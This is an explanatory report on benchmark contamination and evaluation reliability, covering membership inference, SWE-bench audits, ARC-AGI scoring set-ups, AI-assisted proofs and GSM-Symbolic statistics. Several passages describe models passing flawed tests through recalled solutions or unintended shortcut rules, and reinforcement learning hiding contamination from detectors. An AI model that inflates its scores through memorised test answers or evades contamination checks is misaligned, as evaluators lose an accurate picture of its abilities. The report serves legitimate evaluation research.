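In one example, a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, then wrote out a solution and gave the correct answer, 7. The model had clearly seen the question. It is less clear that it had memorised the answer, because a model of this size trained on mathematics might well solve the problem, which only requires counting the divisors of 24 other than 1.

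Contamination of this kind can make a useless training method look effective. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result, then repeated the training on freshly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards gave a steady improvement. They conclude that the random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. This comparison is confounded, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the chat format used in testing.

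Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also the model that Yang, Huang and colleagues greatly improved with ten worked solutions. Some of that improvement may have come from the model's memory of published problems.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical check for text that a model has trained on. A language model tends to give higher next-token probabilities to text from its training data. The standard measure is the loss, the average negative logarithm of those probabilities over a text x of n tokens:

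L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The loss is about 0.11 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if it gives every token 0.5. A low loss is weak evidence that the model has seen a particular item, because simple or formulaic text also has a low loss. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods that combine this evidence across a whole dataset.

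LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect items with a reference set that the model is known not to have seen. It combines several measures, such as the loss, into one score and tests whether the suspect items look more familiar to the model than the reference items by more than chance would explain. The test is valid only if the two sets are otherwise alike. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a small model to imitate the suspect texts and uses the imitations as the reference set, so no natural one is needed. CoDeC places another item from the same dataset before each test item. An example usually helps a model predict unfamiliar material, so if adding one lowers the model's confidence on most items, CoDeC counts the dataset as contaminated.

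Across 335 checks on models with known training data, the methods were right in 201, or 60%, not much better than tossing a coin. Under favourable conditions, LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 checks on sections of a large public training corpus. But it also wrongly identified all three sizes of OLMo 2 as having trained on the training sections of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training sections differ in difficulty or style from the test sections used as the reference.

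Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got 12 of 32 right with 2,000 texts per dataset, roughly the size of a benchmark, because its imitations were easy to tell from real text. With far more data to train the imitator, it got 23 right. CoDeC could tell broad types of source apart but gave nearly the same score to the seen and unseen parts of a dataset.

These errors also limit what a negative result can show. LLM Dataset Inference did not flag Google's Gemma 3 models as having trained on the training section of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Zarzecki and colleagues infer that they probably had not. But the same method missed the training section of a medical exam benchmark in all seven medical models they tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination. It recommends that auditors record what they looked for, what access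 they had, how they calibrated the detector and how they analysed its false alarms.

### Why reasoning models are harder to check

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detection methods on models they had deliberately contaminated. They trained the models on half the questions from each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, then tested whether the methods could distinguish that half from the other. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random seen question above a random unseen one, so 50% is chance.

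They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary reasoning examples, with or without the test questions and a stronger model's solutions to them. Including the test material raised the average benchmark score by 8.8 points. At this stage some detectors worked. LiRA, which compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model, did best at 89%. A detector that used only the loss reached 75%.

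The researchers then gave the contaminated model a short course of reinforcement learning on clean questions. LiRA fell to 80% and the loss detector to 61%. After a longer course, the loss detector and similar ones were close to chance. But the model's score stayed inflated. It averaged 45.6% after the short course, compared with 40.5% for a model that had the same reinforcement learning but had never seen the test questions.

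So the model had not forgotten the questions. Further fine-tuning on clean examples did not hide the contamination either, which suggests that something specific to reinforcement learning hides it. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a common safeguard that ignores an update once it would move a token's probability too far from its previous value. Most detectors depend on the model being more confident about questions it has trained on. In the paper's analysis, the model's correct answers to unseen questions vary more in probability, so clipping discards more of the unusual ones and typical answers have more influence on training. The model's confidence on unseen questions then catches up with its confidence on seen ones. The mathematical analysis relies on simplifying assumptions, but an experiment supports it. When the researchers removed clipping, the loss detector stayed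 at 73%. With another algorithm, it scored 74% without clipping and 58% with it.

Detection was harder still when the contamination came at the end. Wang and colleagues took four finished reasoning models and fine-tuned them only on test questions with chains of thought. Average scores rose by between 3 and 12 points, while LiRA reached only 52–66%, depending on the model. An auditor doesn't have the chains of thought from training and has to work with the model's own answers. The models' confidence also rose about as much on the half of the questions they had not trained on as on the half they had, much as Olmo 3 improved equally on both halves of MuSR. A detector that looks for a gap between seen and unseen questions can't find contamination that benefits both equally.

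### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before a human fixed it. It succeeds if its fix passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and filtered out the unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

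OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, human-written fix and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details, adjusting its approach as it went. One judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples the company published.

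All three models could reproduce human fixes or the exact wording of task descriptions. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact change to Django's login code from the task's identifier and part of one sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change, the file and method it belonged to, and the comment above it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave a fix, including its line numbers, from the task's identifier alone. These examples show that the models had been exposed to test material, but not how common that exposure was. A model that can recite a fix on request also may not have relied on it when solving the task.

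The benchmark also rejected correct work. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description, such as fixes for two further bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

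The benchmark's flaws lowered scores, while exposure to its solutions raised them. A model trained on the human fix can reproduce names and requirements that the task doesn't state, so it can pass a test that an equally able model without that training would fail. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, and amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks. If those 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for its Claude Mythos Preview, so the model must have passed at least about 50 of the 82. It may have recalled the fixes or worked out the hidden requirements from the surrounding code. Some of the flaws may also have been less serious than OpenAI's reviewers thought.

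OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its probing had found less contamination in that benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found many of the same faults in the new benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, identified 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

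The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models were passing some of the broken tasks too. They may have remembered the solutions, but the tests may also have let incomplete fixes pass. In 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little. These errors matter beyond rankings because OpenAI uses coding scores in its safety decisions.

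### How much did exposure change the score?

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) argues that evaluators should look for exposure and also measure its effect. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values. The correct value depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), giving each the facts for a different half of the tasks. For every task, one version of the model had therefore seen the fact and the other had not, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the comparison.

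Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. Most of the gain remained when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points remained when he changed the structure of the data or the programming interface. Yet the exposed models were right only 28–36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, although their training had included each fact 64 times, 32 in each of two formats. The size of the gain depends on Singh's training settings. Because the tasks were impossible to solve without the fact, the size of the gain also does not carry over directly to problems that a model could solve by reasoning.

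Anthropic tried to estimate the effect of memorisation on Claude Mythos Preview's SWE-bench scores. A Claude-based auditor compared each of the model's fixes with the human one and estimated the probability that the model had memorised the human fix. It looked for distinctive comments and for identical code where other solutions were possible, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then recalculated the scores at every possible probability threshold, leaving out the tasks flagged as suspicious. At its reference threshold, which removed 8–15% of each benchmark, the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

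This is good evidence that copied code does not explain the lead, but weaker evidence against other kinds of exposure. A model that remembered only a requirement like `edit_only` and then wrote its own code would leave little for the auditor to find. Some attempts show both reasoning and recall. On one task, the model derived, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the human fix and reproduced its helper functions exactly.

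An evaluator can also test for memorisation by preventing the model from reasoning before it answers. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) argues that a chain of thought can hide memorisation, and proposes a test that forces the model to answer without intermediate steps. Anthropic did something similar with BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. Without search tools or its usual thinking stage, Claude Mythos Preview got 24.0% right, but some of its answers were long and contained real deduction. Among the shorter ones, 15.1% were right, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation.

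A third benchmark in Anthropic's report, CharXiv, shows that exposure can matter little. It consists of questions about charts from scientific papers, and Anthropic found most of the questions and answers in the training data. The company rewrote 100 items so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview scored higher on the new versions than on the originals, as did models from Google and OpenAI. If the models had relied heavily on memorised answers, their scores should have fallen, unless the new versions were easier than Anthropic intended.

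Anthropic had also found many of the images from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark based on exams and textbooks, in its training data. Few of those questions had variants of equal difficulty, so the company could not estimate the effect and left the benchmark out of its report. In such cases an evaluator needs a held-out test, whose questions the model cannot have trained on.

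## What do new tests and previously unsolved problems show?

A model cannot have copied the answer to a question that nobody had written, or nobody had solved, when its training ended. Evaluators therefore write new tests that closely match old ones, use questions newer than the model, keep tests private, or give the model open research problems.

### Twins, dated questions and the recalled share

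In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop further. The scores of the leading models at the time barely dropped. The models tested are now obsolete, but the same comparison can estimate how much of a score comes from memory.

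Suppose a model gets a share P of the public questions right and a share F of equally hard fresh ones. Suppose also that it recalls a share r of the public questions, always gets those right, and does as well on the rest as on the fresh ones. Then

P = r + (1 − r)F, so r = (P − F) / (1 − F).

A model that scores 80% on the public questions and 50% on the fresh ones has a recalled share of 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. Out of 100 public questions, it recalls 60 and solves half of the other 40, for a total of 80. The recalled share is twice the 30-point drop because the model could have solved about half of the recalled questions anyway.

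The estimate changes a lot when the assumptions are slightly off. If recalled answers are right only 90% of the time, the denominator becomes 0.9 − F and the recalled share rises to 75%. If the fresh questions are a little harder, so that a model with no memory of the public questions would score 55% on the public set, the recalled share falls to 56%. The formula also assumes that recall is unrelated to difficulty. A model that recalled only the questions it could already solve would show no gap. With 100 questions in each set, sampling error also means the true gap could plausibly be from 17 to 43 points.

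Recall is also different from exposure. Singh trained his adapters on every private fact they were later asked about, yet the formula would give them a recalled share of only about 4–14%. When Anthropic's rewritten CharXiv questions produced higher scores than the originals, the formula would have given a negative share, a sign that the two sets weren't equally hard or that chance affected the scores.

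A twin test can also miss contamination if the model has trained on the format. After training on near-copies of half the MuSR stories, Olmo 3 did equally well on both halves, so the formula would give a recalled share of about zero.

Annual competitions provide new questions with known release dates, so evaluators don't have to write their own. Reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad on problems that were new that summer, which rules out recall of published solutions. But difficulty varies from year to year, so a model may score lower on the newest problems because they are harder, not because it had memorised the older ones. Once the organisers publish the problems, later models can also train on them.

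### Private puzzles

Keeping the questions secret should keep a test useful for longer. The best-known example is ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, says that each task in the first version was unique, to rule out memorisation, and had too few examples for statistical pattern-matching. Official scores come from unpublished tasks. Commercial models take a "semi-private" set, because anyone who tests a model on a company's servers has to send the company the questions.

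Language models without a chain of thought did badly on the first version of ARC-AGI. After the 2024 ARC Prize competition, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a semi-private set. The second version, released in March 2025, was harder, and the winning entry in that year's competition scored 24% on the private tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

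The foundation doubts that such scores measure only adaptation to new puzzles. Models receive the grids as arrays of digits, with a fixed digit for each colour. When ARC Prize (2025) tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". Those colours match ARC's code, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colour code. The model had evidently learned the format from ARC material. This is not evidence that it had seen the private tasks, because the public ones use the same code.

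Knowing the format can still help. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. Doing this for millions of puzzles could cover the range of possible tasks so densely that few private ones differ much from those the model trained on. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, though it can't tell whether developers intended it or how much it raised scores. To counter this, it makes private tasks differ in kind from the public examples.

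### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also solve a new puzzle with a rule that wouldn't work on the next grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts using ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler ARC-style puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for the output grid and the rule in words, then judged by hand whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or failed to fit them.

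In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input, and a human participant said so. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer but relies on the numerical order of the arbitrary digits that represent colours. In another puzzle, the task is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the objects by size, then by colour number, and removed the first two. That rule fitted all the examples but produced the wrong grid.

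When the grids were given as text, o3 got up to 77.1% right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%, compared with 73.0% for people, who saw images. The best models' rules matched the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. When the models were given images too, they scored only 4–7% without programming tools. They often got the size of the grid wrong, even though a substantial share of their rules were the intended ones. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate their ability to abstract with text and underestimate it with images.

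A model may state a rule it didn't use, but Beger and colleagues found that the output grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. The comparison with people is less reliable. In the text version, the order of the digits is a real pattern that could mislead a model, but people saw colours instead and could not be misled by it. The human rules also came only from puzzles that people had solved correctly.

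A more direct test of a rule is to try it on more grids. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, compared with three in ConceptARC. The best of the open-weight models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Qwen would have solved all ten grids on about 63% of the puzzles if it had either found the correct rule for each puzzle or missed it completely, and on about 1% if its mistakes had fallen at random. The actual result suggests that many of its rules worked on some grids and failed on others, although a slip in writing out a grid also counts as an error. These open models are much weaker than the best commercial models, so the results are only weak evidence of how often the best commercial models use shortcuts.

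### ARC-AGI-3

The third version of ARC-AGI, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, sees what changes, and has to work out what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones, so a rule that fits the first level by accident will probably fail later.

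The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They asked whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player takes. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than that level's median. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score at launch was 0.51%.

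ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two set-ups used for the later scores. The standard set-up is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, the provider adapter, uses the developer's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to compress long conversations. The table gives percentage scores on the semi-private games.

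| Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, March 2026 | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3 | 100 |

ARC Prize's *Results* page also lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the set-up. This is probably an adapter score, since the page's figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra are adapter scores.

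TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the jump from 7.8% to 99.9% many readers saw reported for GPT-6 Astra compares two different set-ups. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. On the standard set-up alone, the best OpenAI score still rose eightfold in two months.

Which column better reflects a model's ability depends on whether taking good notes is part of the test. ARC Prize thinks a sufficiently general system should manage with the standard set-up. But in that set-up a model loses its reasoning after each move unless it writes it down, while a person playing the games would remember theirs. Even at the lowest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than its best standard score. The standard score therefore seems to understate how well it can learn a game.

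Chollet objects to software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Zeng and colleagues' system was made for the benchmark. In July it reached 99% on the public games with older Claude models, but it had them write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program's predictions and plan with it, so some of the credit for the score belongs to the people who designed that procedure. Zeng and colleagues also reran the low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result.

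With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's prediction that models would still need many more actions than people even once they could finish the games. In the standard set-up, Astra tracked the games in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

Stored solutions can't plausibly explain such a result, because the games were unpublished and their makers designed them to be unlike any others. Heavy practice on invented games of the same kind might explain part of it, as with the grid puzzles, but outsiders don't know how much of that practice the models had. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, passed on reports of a genuine advance but said the key unknown was how robust the ability is. The games don't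 settle that, because they all have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Proofs that nobody had written

If a research problem really is open, it guards against recall better than a private test, because there is no correct solution to leak. Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. Only the improvements rule out recall, since a rediscovered solution may have been in the training data.

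The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved it in one attempt in May 2026. Larger results followed in the autumn.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that experts have to read the formal statement themselves, because a proof-checker can't confirm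 that it means what mathematicians intended. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean endorsed the proof the next day.

In December Google DeepMind proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns number systems where factorisation into primes is not unique. If we allow the square root of −5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and its 5-torsion consists of the elements whose fifth power is the identity. Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted in 1984 that for one family of such systems, the imaginary quadratic fields, the average size of the 5-torsion is exactly 2.

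According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, teams of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 worked with one human collaborator, Carlo Pagano, to produce a number theory proof for the case of 5, and Lean checked the main theorems. Mathematicians had settled the corresponding question for 3 in 1971, but for 5 they hadn't even shown that the average was finite. So the model could not have recalled a finished answer, or even a proof that the average was finite.

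The model did more of the reasoning in some of these cases than in others. Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann proof, starting with a simpler setting and then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a key suggestion towards the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Kambhampati's warning about a person who steers a model's guesses applies here to some extent, though Alpöge didn't know the solution either. Steering is a less plausible explanation for other results. 杨's *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文* (2026) reports that in November Google posted six papers on mathematics and theoretical computer science that its Cogentic system had produced from the problem statements alone. One of them gives a method for factoring whole numbers and proves a limit on its running time that mathematicians had previously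 reached only by relying on unproven assumptions.

### Search, recombination and reliability

A correct proof doesn't reveal how many wrong ones came before it. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and a checker recognises the success, then 5,000 attempts will produce at least one correct proof with probability

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

When a checker filters a model's output, a model that is wrong 99.9% of the time can look almost infallible to someone who sees only the checked result. The model's contribution still matters, because the checker can only reject bad steps, and the model has to propose good ones often enough for the search to finish. An argument of 100 steps with two options at each has about 10³⁰ possible routes, far too many to try blindly.

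*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) is unusually informative because it reports failures as well as successes. Its best agent, which used Lean to check its work, solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (2.5%) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences (8.9%). These rates date from May 2026 and are probably higher now. They are remarkable for problems that nobody had solved, but they show why a few famous proofs aren't enough to judge how reliable a system is. A company chooses which problems to attempt and is more likely to announce the successes.

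The first of Kambhampati's two explanations for such successes is that ordinary software often guides the models and checks their output, as Lean does in several of these systems. OpenAI's Bubeck replies that the company's model solved the unit distance problem without such help, and that human mathematicians don't use Lean when they reason either. If the model did work without such help, an external checker can't explain that result.

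Kambhampati's second explanation is that where developers can check answers automatically, a model can train on so many examples of what steps look like that it can assemble a plausible new argument without learning a general way to reason. New proofs can't refute this, since nearly every proof, including those people write, combines known techniques. But to solve an open problem with a long argument that holds up, a model has to choose steps that fit that problem, which takes more than imitating how mathematics looks, whether or not one calls that ability reasoning.

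The two readings differ more in what they predict outside mathematics. If a model's skill comes mostly from training on checkable steps, it should weaken in subjects where nobody can check answers automatically. *ARC-AGI-3* argued similarly in spring 2026 that reasoning models can automate work where they have enough knowledge of the subject and exact feedback on correctness. If Bubeck is right that the models reason as people do, more of the skill should carry over to subjects without automatic checks. Proofs can't show which prediction is right, because mathematics is among the easiest subjects to check.

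## Do scores survive changes that should not matter?

A perturbation test takes existing problems, changes features that should not affect whether they can be solved, such as names, numbers or wording, and compares scores before and after. A model that relied on the familiar version should do worse on the altered one. The method takes little effort and works in any subject that has a benchmark, including those where no computer can check a proof. But a drop in the score is informative only if the altered problems are no harder than the originals and the drop is larger than chance would produce. The best-known test of this kind had problems with both conditions.

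### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. In one question, 31 of 62 toys are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are stacking rings and the rest are bouncy balls. The numbers vary in the template, but the number of bouncy balls is always the total minus the other toys. Filling in each template 50 times gave 50 altered test sets of 100 questions each.

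The researchers tested 25 models, giving them eight solved examples and having them write a chain of thought before each answer. Of these, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on a typical altered set. Microsoft's small Phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o slipped only from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names in the questions had little effect, but changing the numbers had more. Scores also varied from one altered set to another, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

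Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the models' training data. They also concluded more broadly that language models of the time could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to replicate steps seen in training. Those models are now obsolete, but people still cite the conclusion, and later tests use the same design.

### How large a drop could be chance?

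If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 85% on 100 questions has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 0.036, or about 7 points either way. A model that scores 85% on the originals and 80% on the variants may therefore be equally good at both. The variation between altered sets is also unremarkable, because chance alone would typically spread 50 such scores over about 16 points.

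Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov tested whether each model's drop in score was statistically significant in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the altered questions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. When they pooled the largest model from each of seven families, they found weak evidence of an overall drop (p = 0.047).

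Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. Their own test had found significant drops for most models, but it treated the score on the original problems as exact, even though that score came from only 100 answers. They acknowledged that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions because a solver that has understood a problem does not answer at random. It should solve the original and every version with new names, or fail them all. They compared this to a pupil who may score 50% every time on a test of ten primary-school and ten secondary-school questions, with no randomness.

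The reply is right that questions differ and that the simple formula ignores this. Suppose a model always solves 80 of the 100 questions, never solves 10, and solves the other 10 half the time. Its average is still 85%, but the margin for a repeat on the same questions is only about 3 points. A 5-point drop would therefore be harder to dismiss.

The reply is less convincing as a defence of the broader conclusion. It compares the models with a solver that never makes mistakes. A person who understood every problem but made an arithmetic mistake in one out of ten would also fail that standard. There is also a selection effect, because the questions a model got right on one attempt include some it got right by luck. Its score on changed versions of those questions will therefore fall even if the changes have no effect.

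### Comparing each question with its own variants

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the 25 models with a method that takes account of differences between questions. They used a mixed model, a type of regression for data that come in groups. Here each group consists of an original question and its 50 variants:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + bV + u.

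P is the probability of a correct answer. V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, so b measures the effect of altering the question. The last term, u, is a random effect that represents how easy each of the 100 questions is for the model. Without it, the regression would treat 50 versions of one hard problem as 50 independent pieces of evidence.

To estimate how uncertain b was, the researchers refitted the regression 2,000 times for each model, each time using 100 questions drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. A change counted as significant if fewer than 2.5% of the fits gave its effect the opposite sign from the rest.

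Eight of the 20 models' scores changed significantly, and all eight dropped. With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one should be significant by chance. After a standard correction for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant. The table gives the eight models' scores in per cent and the uncorrected p-values. The last column shows the p-value when the regression also accounts for the size of the numbers.

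| Model | Originals | Variants | p | p, allowing for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.013 | 0.239 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.025 | 0.207 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
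| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.043 | 0.133 |

The other 12 models may also have been affected. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average change was a drop of 5.3 points. A hundred questions are too few to detect a drop of that size reliably in a single model. But the 19 drops aren't independent evidence, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be easier than their variants, all the models' scores would drop together.

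The originals seem to have been easier in one respect, because they contain smaller numbers. The template for the toy problem draws the total from 100 to 500, so it can't produce the original 62. Długosz and colleagues confirmed this difference across the whole dataset. They then measured each question's numerical load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, which roughly tracks how many digits it contains. The toy problem's load is 5.1, and a variant with 40, 30, 30 and 200 would have a load of 6.9. When the regression included this measure, four of the eight drops were no longer significant.

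Mirzadeh and colleagues had dismissed arithmetic errors as an explanation for the lower scores. They found that 98.9% of Gemma 2 9B's written calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered questions. But small differences add up over a solution. If a problem takes four calculations and errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is 95.7% at the first rate and 93.4% at the second, so arithmetic alone would lower the score by about 2 points. For Phi-3.5-mini on the toy problem, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that larger numbers alone would lower the score by 4.5 points.

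To look for other causes, Długosz and colleagues changed the solved examples in the prompt. In one version the examples solved each problem in reworded sentences, and in another they first listed the given quantities and the goal. In two more versions, the model wrote a short program that a computer ran, so the model didn't have to do the arithmetic.

The drops seemed to have different causes in different models. Phi-2's drop remained with the worded prompts but disappeared with the programs, which suggests weak arithmetic. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the examples listed the quantities first, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to what. Llama 3 8B had trouble with the format. Its score on the originals fell from 55% to 21% with the reworded examples, and it often returned nothing. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral dropped significantly only with the standard GSM8K examples,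 and larger numbers did not explain their drops. The researchers found no better explanation for these two models' drops than reliance on patterns learned in training.

These diagnoses are tentative, as the study says. With the reworded examples, Gemma 2 9B still scored 5.5 points lower on the variants. That drop isn't statistically significant, but it also isn't clearly different from the original 7.9-point drop.

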